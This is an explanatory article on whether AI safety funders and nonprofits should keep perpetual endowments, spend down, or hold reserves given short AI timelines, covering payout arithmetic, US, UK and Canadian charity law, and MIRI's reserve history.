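# Perpetual endowments and spend-down strategies for AI safety organizations under short timelines

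## What are endowment, spend-down and reserves, and what do short timelines change?

AI safety organizations are research groups, policy institutes and training programs that try to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. Some hold capital, meaning money beyond what they need for the current year, and so do many of the donors and foundations that support them. They can keep this money forever and live on the returns, spend all of it by a chosen date, or hold only enough to get through a bad year or two. Universities and hospitals have long faced this choice, usually assuming that the need they serve will last at least as long as they do.

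Many people in AI safety think it likely that *transformative AI*, AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive within a few years, a view called *short timelines*. If they are right, money saved for later may come too late to help. But an organization that spends fast may have no money left when it could do the most.

### Policies and holders

A *perpetual endowment* is capital that its holder keeps permanently, spending each year only the share it thinks is sustainable. A *spend-down* is a deliberate plan to spend all of the capital and its returns by a certain date or event. The *payout rate* under either policy is the share of the fund's assets that the holder spends or grants in a year.

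An *operating reserve* has the narrower purpose of covering a nonprofit's own costs if its income stops. It is unrestricted money, which no donor has tied to a particular project. Nonprofits usually measure it by *runway*, the time they can keep operating at their planned spending with no new income. A nonprofit with $15M in reserve and planned spending of $10M a year has 18 months of runway. If it hires more staff and its planned spending rises to $15M a year, its runway falls to 12 months, even though the reserve is still $15M.

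The choice means different things depending on who holds the money. A donor may keep it in their own name or in a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a sponsoring charity that lets the donor take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later. Waiting does a donor little harm, since nobody's salary depends on the decision. A foundation exists mainly to make grants. In the United States it is typically a *private foundation*, which usually has a single source of money and must by law pay out a minimum each year. An operating nonprofit does the research, training or policy work itself. It is usually a *public charity*, which generally has broad public support and no general minimum payout. Few operating nonprofits have enough capital to consider an endowment, but a *windfall* (a sudden gift or gain many times the yearly budget) can force one to decide.

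Spending can mean different things for a foundation and for the nonprofits it funds. When a foundation grants $5M and the recipient puts it in reserve, the foundation has spent the money, but nobody has yet used it to do any work. When the foundation finishes spending down, the groups it supports lose that income. A foundation that spends down to zero closes a grants office, while an operating nonprofit that does so dismisses its researchers and breaks up a team that may have taken years to assemble.

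### The arithmetic

The calculations use the *real* return, which is growth after inflation. If investments earn 8% in a year in which prices rise 3%, the real return is 1.08/1.03 − 1, or about 4.9%. A perpetual fund that wants to keep its purchasing power can spend about its real return. With capital P and real return r, yearly spending A is:

A = P × r

For a spend-down, suppose the holder wants n equal payments, in constant dollars, at the end of each year. A payment due in k years requires only A/(1+r)^k today, because the money earns returns while it waits. The n amounts must add up to the capital:

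P = A/(1+r) + A/(1+r)² + … + A/(1+r)^n = A × (1 − (1+r)^−n) / r

Solving for the payment gives the standard annuity formula:

A = P × r / (1 − (1+r)^−n)

As n grows, (1+r)^−n shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches P × r, so a perpetual endowment is a spend-down with an infinite horizon. The table applies both formulas to a $100M fund with a 5% real return.

| Plan | Spending per year | Spent by end of year 5 | Held at end of year 5 |
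|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual | $5M | $25M | $100M |
| 20 years | $8.0M | $40.1M | $83.3M |
| 10 years | $12.95M | $64.8M | $56.1M |
| 5 years | $23.1M | $115.5M | $0 |

If transformative AI arrives just after year 5, the perpetual fund will have spent $25M on preparing for it and will still hold the full $100M. The five-year fund will have spent more than four times as much and will have nothing left. If transformative AI arrives after year 24 instead, the perpetual fund will have spent more in total than the five-year fund, with its capital still intact.

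A long spend-down pays out only slightly more each year than a perpetual endowment. A 50-year plan pays about $5.5M a year, compared with about $5M for an endowment. The choice of horizon therefore matters most to a holder seriously considering ten years or fewer. By the same formula, an operating nonprofit with $100M and costs of $10M a year could run for a little over 14 years without raising any money.

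The example assumes a steady 5% return. Real returns vary, and a five-year fund that loses a quarter of its value in the first year has little time to recover. The example also assumes that a dollar of spending is equally useful in every year, which short timelines put in doubt.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026 several forecasters sharply shortened their AI timelines in response to a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

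Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes a much larger speedup in research labor. AI capability grows with computing power and with better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, the labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's very uncertain guess is that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally. If the gains compound, they lead to an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI does most AI research and progress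 speeds up sharply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Like other outside readers, Cotra had only the public version, which lacks most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, drew dates from the report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods disagree by more than a year:

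- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line leads to July or September 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report leads to mid-2028.
- The group's own model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's figure, has a median of February 2027.

Most of these methods depend on data from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They also could not determine why their earlier model had failed. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of the AI-driven acceleration they now infer at less than 4%.

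Others moved in the same direction. Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that experts were saying superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more cautious in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

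A standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) forecasts much longer timelines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to a survey from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which implies an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. The same experts gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society will be comparable to that of agriculture or of the rise of humans,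 a threshold closer to what "transformative" means here.

The panel answered half a year before METR's report, and its short-range forecasts were already proving too slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that they were generally too slow. Superforecasters were the furthest behind, AI experts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

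This is a good reason to move the panel's dates closer, but it does not refute the people who hold them. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward human-level AI. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* noted that the field's leaders are selected for high concern about AI, and probably to a lesser extent for short timelines. Funders in this field mostly talk to such people, so there is also a social effect to allow for.

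Forecast dates also change faster than any spending plan can. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change and somewhat more confidence. The November revision followed within three months, so a board that had used the August update to set a ten-year spend-down that month would have had to reconsider the plan before making its first payment.

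### Two ways to be wrong

If a $100M fund starts in January 2027 and AI outperforms top experts by the end of that year, the ten-year plan will have made one payment of $12.95M and still hold about $92M. The five-year plan will still hold about $82M. On the shortest forecasts, then, a spend-down that most foundations would consider hasty is far too slow. On the panel's median figures, however, there is a better than four in five chance that artificial general intelligence will not have arrived when the ten-year fund closes at the end of 2036.

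The choice risks two errors: a fund can still have money when it no longer matters, or run out while it still does. How these risks trade off depends on the *hazard rate* (the chance that an event happens this year, given that it has not happened yet). If, purely for illustration, the hazard rate for transformative AI is a constant 20% a year, the chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.8^n. A five-year fund then has a 33% chance of running out before transformative AI arrives, and a ten-year fund an 11% chance. A perpetual fund never runs out, but there is a 49% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, when the fund has spent at most $15M of its returns and none of its capital. Real hazard rates are not constant. Someone who accepts the November forecasts would put the rate very high for 2027 and 2028, and might lower it again if those years passed without transformative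 AI.

Mowshowitz considers any kind of plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it counts on 2027 and has no fallback in case things take longer. Governments or companies could also deliberately slow development, which would lengthen every forecast above.

It is less clear when money stops mattering. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI reaches a given capability from the date when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a funder should care mainly about the second. The two could be months or many years apart, and few forecasters estimate the second.

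*Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note that its publisher, Forethought, describes as rough, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. When to spend depends on how likely each world is and on *leverage*, the good that a given effort would do there. The note estimates only leverage. In the 2027 world, AI safety donors are rich from their investments in AI companies, but they probably cannot spend most of the money well in time because the field has too few trained people. This limit is the field's *absorptive capacity*, meaning how much more money it can use in a year before each dollar achieves much less. Forethought concludes that, for preventing an AI takeover, both work and money have the most leverage if automation comes in two to ten years. Direct work has the most leverage toward the early end of that range, and funding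 toward the late end.

If that is correct, a donor or foundation can reasonably plan for somewhat later dates than the ones it thinks most probable. The argument does not apply to an operating nonprofit whose researchers are already at work, because such a group can do its most valuable work if timelines are short. A large unspent balance in 2027 would be the worse mistake for that group.

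## What does the law require a charitable fund to spend each year?

How much a charitable fund must spend each year depends mostly on its tax status. In the United States, federal law sets a yearly minimum for private foundations, but not for most operating nonprofits or individual donor-advised accounts. State law, however, can stop a charity from spending an endowment quickly if the donor meant the money to last. These rules long predate concern about short timelines, but they still limit how long a foundation can wait to spend and how fast a nonprofit can draw on its capital.

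### Private foundations

Before 1970 a donor could deduct a gift to a foundation that then kept the money. Congress responded with section 4942 of the Internal Revenue Code, which the IRS says was meant to shorten the delay between the donor's deduction and the benefit to charity. Congress fixed the minimum annual payout rate at 5% in 1976. In 1981 it dropped the requirement that foundations pay out all their investment income when that exceeded the 5% minimum.

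Every private foundation files a yearly return, and the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2026) give the calculation:

1. Average the market value of the year's assets, using monthly figures for listed securities and cash. Leave out assets that the foundation uses directly for charity, such as its offices, and subtract any debt it took on to buy the rest.
2. Deduct 1.5% as an allowance for working cash, and take 5% of what remains.
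3. Subtract the foundation's taxes, chiefly a 1.39% tax on net investment income. Add back any grants that recipients have repaid.

The result is the *distributable amount*, and the foundation has until the end of the following year to pay it. Grants to public charities count toward it, as do reasonable administrative costs, program staff and equipment for charitable work. Investment management costs do not count. Grants to organizations that the foundation controls, or to other grantmaking private foundations, generally do not count either, unless the recipient promptly passes the money on. A grant to an AI safety nonprofit counts in full even if the nonprofit puts it straight into its reserve.

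For example, a foundation whose assets average $100M in 2026, all in listed securities and cash, subtracts the 1.5% allowance and takes 5% of the remaining $98.5M, which is $4,925,000. If it has $4M of net investment income, it owes $55,600 in tax, which leaves a distributable amount of $4,869,400. If it has paid out only $4M by the end of 2027, it owes a 30% tax on the $869,400 shortfall, or $260,820, and must still pay out the shortfall itself. The full statute, in Missouri Southern State University's *Code Sections*, adds a 100% tax on whatever remains unpaid when the IRS assesses the 30% tax or sends formal notice of it, unless the foundation corrects the failure in time. Inside Philanthropy's *Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets* reported that the Musk Foundation risked the 30% tax on a shortfall from 2022.

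If the same foundation decides that timelines are short and grants $20M in 2027, the IRS credits the payments first to the previous year's requirement, then to the current year's, and then to capital. Roughly $10M would be left over after both requirements, and the foundation could carry this excess forward for up to five years. The excess would cover about two more years of minimum payments, so the foundation could stop making grants for that long. Any excess it doesn't use within the five years is lost. In one of the IRS's examples, a foundation has $100,000 of excess that expires at the end of the year. It must distribute $110,000 and pays $90,000, so it can use only $20,000 of the old excess and loses the other $80,000.

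A foundation that wants to wait can also delay some of its spending. If it receives its first money in January 2027, it need not pay out anything until the end of 2028, by which time the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect superhuman AI researchers to exist. It can also count money as paid when it makes a *set-aside*, a commitment to spend a sum on a specific project within five years. Either the IRS must agree in advance that the project will go better that way than with immediate payment, or the foundation must pass a test based on its cash payments. The test is lenient for new foundations. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, their cash payments over the first four years need only equal the sum of 20% of the first year's distributable amount, 40% of the second's, 60% of the third's and 80% of the fourth's. A foundation owing $5M each year could therefore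 pay $10M in cash over four years instead of $20M, if it set the rest aside for specific projects. Money reserved for unspecified needs when transformative AI arrives would not qualify.

Section 4942 has no upper limit, so a private foundation can spend everything at once unless its charter or a donor's terms prevent it. For a funder that would rather save, the 5% minimum payout has a moderate cost. With a 5% real return, a $100M fund that paid out nothing would grow to about $163M in ten years, while one that paid the minimum would stay at roughly $100M. Recent returns have been much higher. Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns* (2026) covers 115 client foundations, whose median return in 2025 was in double digits for the third year running. At such returns, a foundation can pay out the minimum every year and still grow.

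### Foundations that run their own research

An AI safety institute with one rich backer may be a private foundation even though it makes no grants. It can then apply to be a *private operating foundation*, which is exempt from the tax on undistributed income. The IRS requires such a foundation to spend at least 85% of its adjusted net income, or of its 5% minimum investment return if that is lower, directly on its own charitable activities. It must also pass one of three further tests:

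- It devotes well over half of its assets directly to its charitable work.
- It normally spends at least two thirds of its minimum investment return on that work.
- It draws nearly all of its support, apart from investment income, from the public and at least five other exempt organizations, with no more than a quarter from any one of them.

An endowed research institute would most likely rely on the spending test, which requires it to spend two thirds of 5%, or about 3.3%, of its investments each year. With $100M in investments and $2M of adjusted net income, it would have to spend about $3.3M a year on its own research. An institute that is using its money will spend far more. The main obstacle to qualifying is grantmaking. According to the IRS's *Request for private operating foundation classification under IRC 4942(j)(3)*, an organization that mostly makes grants generally does not qualify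 unless it stays significantly involved in the work it pays for.

### Public charities and endowments

If a donor gives a public charity $50M with no conditions, the board can spend it in a year or keep it for a century.

Nearly every state regulates gifts made on endowment terms through its own version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a 2006 model law. UT Law CLE, a legal education program, counts 49 states, all but Pennsylvania. The act sets no fixed limit on spending but requires the board to act prudently, considering factors such as how long the donor meant the fund to last, the charity's purposes and other resources, inflation and expected returns.

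The act also offers states an optional clause, which Utah adopted in its code as *Rebuttable presumption of imprudence*. Under this clause, the law presumes that a charity acted imprudently if it appropriates more in a year than 7% of an endowment's average value over at least three years. The board can rebut this presumption by showing that it acted prudently. *Navigating the New Endowment Landscape Under UPMIFA and FAS 117-1*, a guide from the law firm Robinson Bradshaw, notes that other states left the clause out to give boards more discretion, and advises boards everywhere to record their reasons.

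Most spend-downs would exceed 7%. With a 5% real return, any plan shorter than about 26 years exceeds that rate in its first year, and a longer plan passes it later, as the capital shrinks. A board could argue that prudence means spending before transformative AI arrives. But the donor's wish that the fund should last would count heavily against that argument, and it would be awkward to rely in court on a forecast that has just moved by a year or more.

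These limits don't apply to every fund called an endowment. Dryburgh (2017), in *The Law of Endowments*, explains that a true endowment exists only where the donor's terms prevent the charity from spending the whole gift at once. If the board takes unrestricted money and calls it an endowment, it has made a *quasi-endowment*, and a later board can vote to spend it. The same distinction applies to private foundations. A living donor can also agree in writing to lift a restriction, which is probably the simplest remedy for AI safety groups, since most of their donors are alive.

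### How a large gift can change a charity's status

A charity that relies on donations usually stays a public charity by passing a *public support test*, which covers the current year and the previous four. At least a third of its support over that period should come from the public. Gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count as public only up to 2% of total support, while grants from governments and other public charities generally count in full. A nonprofit that depends on one private foundation can therefore be close to failing the test even before it receives a windfall.

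Suppose a charity has raised $20M over five years from many small donors, and then one person gives it $100M. Its total support is $120M, but only $2.4M of the large gift counts as public support, so the public share is 22.4/120, or about 19%. A charity with a share between 10% and a third can keep its public charity status by showing that it is set up to attract public support and tries to do so. If the gift were $300M, the share would be about 8%, below the 10% floor. A gift as large as the cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy nonprofit, received in 2021 raises this problem immediately.

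The charity may be able to exclude the gift from the calculation as an *unusual grant*, one that is unexpectedly large and comes from a donor with no control over the charity. It also normally has to fail the public support test two years in a row before it loses its status. But the unusual grant exception does not cover the gift's later earnings. If the charity invests $300M and receives 4% a year in interest and dividends, it adds $12M of non-public support to about $4M of public donations, and the public share settles at 25%. Keeping a windfall permanently can therefore threaten public charity status even if receiving it did not, and spending it quickly reduces that risk.

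The IRS enforces these rules. Its *Determination Letter 201925019* (2019) reclassified a public charity as a private foundation, which then owed both the tax on investment income and the tax on undistributed income. The organization had qualified under a related test for charities with broad support or fee income, but it failed the public-support requirement in several years and received more than a third of its support from investments.

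The law also limits how much of a business a private foundation may own. A foundation and its insiders, who include its major donors and their families, may together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if outsiders have effective control. A foundation that holds no more than 2% is exempt. Foundations usually have five years to sell excess shares they receive as a gift. The limit matters for AI safety because much of the field's money comes from stakes in AI companies, and when a founder donates some shares, the ones they keep still count toward the limit. It would be especially awkward for a holder such as the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth lies mostly in one company. Similar limits apply to donor-advised funds, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 4720*.

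### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised account has no legal minimum payout, so a donor who opens one in 2026 can leave it untouched through any intelligence explosion that follows. The sponsor that holds the account is a public charity and legally owns the money, but it nearly always follows the donor's advice.

Sponsors defend this freedom by citing a high aggregate payout rate. TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context* quotes the industry's main annual report, which put the rate at 25.3% for fiscal 2024, when 3.56 million accounts granted $64.89B and ended the year with $326.45B in assets. That rate divides the year's grants by the assets at the end of the previous year, so money that came in during the year can increase the grants but not the base. The rate is 16.6% if the base is instead the year-end balance plus the grants, which is everything the accounts could have granted.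 Andreoni and Madoff (2020), in *Calculating DAF Payout and What We Learn When We Do It Correctly*, found that the industry's method overstates payout by more than half, and 25.3% exceeds 16.6% by a similar proportion. Institute for Policy Studies' *DAF-to-DAF giving reached $7 billion in 2024* estimates that about a ninth of the grant total merely moved from one sponsor to another.

An average payout rate doesn't show how many donor-advised fund accounts are idle. If one of two $1M accounts grants $500,000 and the other grants nothing, their combined payout rate is 25%. *The National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (DAF Research Collaborative, 2024) looked at individual accounts and found that 22% had made no grant in three years. The mean payout rate was 18%, but the median was 9%.

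Large donor-advised funds, the kind that matter most to AI safety, seem to distribute their assets more slowly than small ones. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New study shows that majority of donor-advised funds are sending little* reports that at community foundations in Michigan, the smallest accounts distributed 46.3% of their assets in 2020, while those above about $500,000 distributed 4.6%. A slow account hasn't necessarily been forgotten, since the donor may be saving for a particular purpose. The Chronicle's *Biggest donor-advised funds are slower to distribute assets, study finds* describes another set of accounts, in which 42% of those opened in 2017 had granted their whole opening contribution by the end of 2020, while 14% of all accounts showed no activity in four years. When an account has been idle for some time, often three years, many community foundations make grants from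 it themselves.

A private foundation can also meet its 5% requirement by granting to a donor-advised fund, where the money can stay indefinitely. The Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which two US senators introduced in 2021, would have largely prevented this. It would also have required donors to these funds who wanted the full deduction immediately to ensure the money was granted within 15 years. Congress did not pass the bill. DeVaan and Collins, who favor reform, wrote in *Will New Laws Force More Payout?* (2025) that new payout laws were unlikely in 2026. Even the bill's 15-year limit would do little to speed up giving by a donor who expects transformative AI in two years.

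### The United Kingdom and Canada

England and Wales set no minimum percentage that a charity must spend each year. Trustees should normally use income within a reasonable time, but they may not spend the capital of a *permanent endowment*, a fund whose terms require them to preserve it. Under the Charities Act 2011, as amended in 2022, they can resolve to release the capital if they conclude that spending it would serve the charity's purposes better. The regulator, the Charity Commission, can refuse if the fund is worth more than £25,000. Trustees can also borrow up to a quarter of the endowment's value if they repay it within 20 years. An English or Welsh board with short timelines therefore has a clearer route to its capital than most American boards.

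Canada sets a minimum for annual spending, the *disbursement quota*, for operating charities as well as foundations. Since 2023, a charity above a small asset threshold has had to spend 3.5% of the first C$1M of property that it does not use for its own activities or administration, and 5% of the rest. On C$100M, the quota is C$4.985M a year. Spending on the charity's own programs counts, so a research group with that much property that spends C$10M a year on its programs already meets the quota.

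| Holder | Minimum yearly spending | Legal restraint on spending capital |
|---|---|---|
| US private foundation | About 5% of investments | None, unless a donor restricted the fund |
| US private operating foundation | Often about 3.3%, on its own work | None, unless a donor restricted the fund |
| US public charity, unrestricted money | None | None |
| US public charity, donor-restricted endowment | None | Prudence; in some states a presumption against more than 7% |
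| US donor-advised account | None | None |
| Charity in England or Wales | No percentage | Trustees must release permanent endowment first |
| Canadian charity | 3.5% of the first C$1M, then 5% | Only the donor's terms |

### Does the floor become the norm?

Critics often claim that American foundations treat the 5% minimum as a target. *Foundation giving is up—but what about the payout rate?* (Sato, 2026), which reports a survey by the data organization Candid, provides the best recent evidence for this. Of 288 independent foundations, 142 put their 2025 payout rate between 5% and 5.4%, and only 17 put it between 5.5% and 5.9%. The median has been 5% for five years, through a pandemic, high inflation and large market swings. One respondent described working backward to the rate from a line on the tax form, a habit that Fortune's *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (2026) criticizes.

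The law probably accounts for much of the clustering near 5%, because estimates of a sustainable rate differ from one investor to the next and would not by themselves produce so sharp a drop just above 5.4%. Even without the law, many foundations that want to last forever would probably stay near 5%, which is close to what a perpetual fund can afford to spend. American universities have no such minimum to meet, and they typically spend between 4% and 5% of their endowments each year.

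Other data show more variety. The IRS's *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022* (2026) reports a median payout of 5.71% for 2022, based on tax returns, which cover far more small foundations. NCFP's *More Family Foundations are Paying More than Five Percent Annually* reports that the share of family foundations paying only the minimum fell from 38% in 2015 to 25% in 2025. Even in Candid's survey, about a third paid 6% or more, although the survey left out foundations that were deliberately spending down. Only 8% of the foundations Candid approached replied, so its percentages are imprecise.

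The largest foundations stay closest to the minimum. Flannery (2023), in *The 5 Percent Foundation Payout Requirement May Be a Floor*, found that the median payout rate among foundations with at least $1B was between 4.6% and 5.4% each year from 2015 to 2021, and usually 5.0% or 5.1%. A rate under 5% doesn't necessarily break the law, because this year's payment can be based on last year's assets. If a fund has since grown by 10%, a payment of 5% of its old value is only about 4.5% of its new value.

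Boards can quickly depart from the 5% norm. The MacArthur Foundation had budgeted 5% for 2025, but after federal funding cuts it promised at least 6%. Palfrey (2026), in *Transparency for Accountability*, reports that it spent $647M, or 7.1%, $190M more than planned. Living donors also seem to raise payout rates slightly. *The Quick Spending and the Dead* (2021) compared tax returns with data on founders and found that payout rates fall by about 7% (a few tenths of a percentage point for a typical foundation) once the last living donor dies. Most large AI safety donors are alive and can set whatever rate they like. If they leave the decision to their lawyers and accountants, the rate will probably be 5%.

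## How much money do alignment nonprofits keep in reserve?

US law sets no minimum payout for public charities, so the board of an operating nonprofit decides how much to hold. Among the AI safety groups that publish figures, reserves range from almost nothing to more than three years of spending.

### Setting a target

Candid's *How much should my nonprofit have in its operating reserve?* gives the usual advice for nonprofits of all kinds, which is to keep three to six months of expenses in reserve, and never less than one full payroll or more than two years' budget. Nonprofits that rely on periodic grants need larger reserves than those with steady fees. Georgetown University's *Using Operating Reserves During a Crisis* treats reserves of less than three months as a sign of financial weakness.

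The Kendeda Fund's *Operating Reserves for Organizational Resilience* cites a nonprofit working group that applies the three-month minimum to the point when reserves are lowest during the year. A charity that raises most of its money each December and starts January with 12 months of spending will be nearly broke when the next fundraiser begins. To stay above three months throughout the year, it has to start with 15.

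Candid also advises using reserves for timing problems, not for deficits. A reserve solves the problem if a grant arrives four months late, but if a funder leaves for good, it only gives the nonprofit time to replace the money or cut costs. AI safety has few major funders, so a nonprofit in the field needs to know how long it would take to replace one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, has put a figure on this. When it was short of money at the end of 2022, Center on Long-Term Risk set a minimum goal of nine months' runway, because that would leave enough time to seek a grant from a large institutional funder. If the funder refuses, the organization also needs money to close properly. A simple target is therefore:

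Reserve = monthly spending × months needed to replace a funder + cost of closing down

Judging by the accounts of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, a year of reserves would roughly cover nine months of trying to replace a large funder, followed by an orderly closure if that failed. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that it owed $736,000 in rent through 2027 and that its staff cost about $380,000 a month. Closing and giving everyone three months' pay would therefore cost about $1.9M, less whatever MIRI recovered by subletting. Its 2026 budget was about $8M, so nine months of normal work would cost another $6M. The total is $7.9M, or about a year of spending.

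An organization that closes with money left can also pass some on. The Swiss foundation that once ran the Center on Long-Term Risk began liquidating in 2024 and, according to the center's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), transferred donations to the center to support its work.

### Which money counts

An operating reserve includes only money that can pay general expenses. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025) list $15.2M in net assets at the end of 2024, of which donors had restricted $6.25M. Excluding the restricted money, MIRI had $8.7M available for general spending within a year, which would cover less than 14 months at its 2025 spending rate.

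The lower figure was an underestimate, because a donor had restricted nearly all of that $6.25M only by date, and MIRI could spend it from 2025. With that money included, MIRI had about $15M, or more than 23 months of runway. If the donor had restricted the money to one research project, MIRI could have spent it on that project but not on the salaries of other staff. An outsider estimating a charity's runway therefore has to find out why each large sum is restricted.

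Tax filings can also mislead because accounting rules count a multi-year gift as revenue when the charity receives it. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows revenue of $1.53M for 2024 against expenses of $6.51M. That gap could be mistaken for a collapse, because money that arrived in 2021 doesn't appear as revenue in the year MIRI spends it.

Promised money is harder to classify, so the Center on Long-Term Risk sets two minimums. It always keeps at least three months of operating expenses, which it put at about £452,000, in its own bank accounts. It keeps at least six months of expenses when it also counts money that others owe it, have committed to it or are holding for it. This seems sensible, since a funder in trouble can delay a promised payment but can't take back money already in the bank.

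*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments that the research nonprofit won in 2025. Because the money will pay for a significant expansion, much of it will raise the nonprofit's yearly costs, and its runway will grow by much less than the total suggests.

### MIRI's six years without a fundraiser

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on technical research into how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. It now tries to persuade governments and the public to stop the race to superintelligence. A few large gifts paid for this change. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker, gave about $7.7M in 2020. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (MIRI, 2021) describes two later cryptocurrency gifts: 3,001 MKR tokens from an anonymous investor, which MIRI sold for $15.6M, and ether worth $4.4M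 from Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5M of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6M from 2025. MIRI compared this to a multi-year grant in its *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021). The donor in effect chose a five-year spend-down for MIRI with the largest amount at the end, a schedule that someone who expected transformative AI by 2024 would not have chosen.

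MIRI then ran no fundraiser until December 2025. In practice it was slowly spending down a windfall, though it called the money a reserve. Its net assets fell from $23.8M at the end of 2022 to $15.2M two years later. In 2024 it received just under $600,000 in donations and grants, while its investments earned $1.4M, more than a fifth of that year's costs.

MIRI's runway was also hard to predict. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) expected its $16M to last just over two years and cancelled a planned fundraiser. It projected spending of $5.6M for 2024 and $6.5M to $7M for 2025; the audited figures were $6.5M and $7.7M. Errors of this size are normal for a growing organization, but together they shortened the runway by several months.

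A year later, MIRI (2025) expected to have spent about $7.1M in 2025 and to have $10M left. Its median projected budget for 2026 was $8M, so its goal of two years' reserves required $16M, and it set out to raise the missing $6M. Its stretch target was to raise $10M, which would have brought the reserve to $20M, enough for two years at about $10M a year, the upper end of its projections.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised $3.4M. About 350 donors gave $1.8M, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $1.6M in matching money. More than 70% of the donations arrived on or after December 25, so MIRI could not have known the total even a week before the deadline. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9M to meet the goal. Shortly afterward Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports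 Coefficient Giving, gave $10M.

MIRI estimates that the gifts roughly tripled its reserves. Together with the expected $10M, they bring the total to $26.3M, enough for about 39 months at $8M a year. Under its rule of holding two years of reserves, MIRI could now spend about $13M a year.

The episode also shows how much MIRI depends on markets. Five of the 12 largest donors listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* are cryptocurrency investors or developers, and MIRI suspects that a fall in cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 reduced what it raised that December. MIRI also held $9.3M in equities at the end of 2025. If stocks fell by 30%, it would lose about $2.8M, or four months of runway, possibly when its donors had also become poorer.

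### Why keep two years of money if catastrophe is near?

MIRI says a two-year reserve lets it hire staff and start long projects with more confidence, and decide when to focus on fundraising. It favors a reserve of this size even though it believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that the next few years may be an especially important time to act.

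MIRI spends its full budget every year and keeps its reserve in case new money doesn't arrive. It could have done more work by spending the reserve.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that within a year MIRI will no longer be able to influence events. The $8M it holds for the second year then has a 30% chance of being useless. Spending that money in the first year would be better if each extra dollar did more than 70% as much good as a dollar spent in the second year while MIRI could still influence events. That may be hard to achieve, because MIRI would have to double its budget at once and then dismiss people a year later if no new money came. On the other hand, donations usually replace part of what an organization spends, so a reserve often sits unused for much longer than a year, and the chance that it is never used in time is then higher than 30%.

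The reserve's largest benefit to MIRI was probably independence. MIRI began to scale back its technical research in late 2020 and moved toward public communication and policy from 2023. In 2024 it still didn't know how many of its earlier funders would support the new work. With less money, it would have had to persuade them before changing direction, and some might have refused. But the reserve also let MIRI go years without finding out whether donors thought the new strategy was worth funding. When it did ask for donations, 195 of the roughly 350 donors were new.

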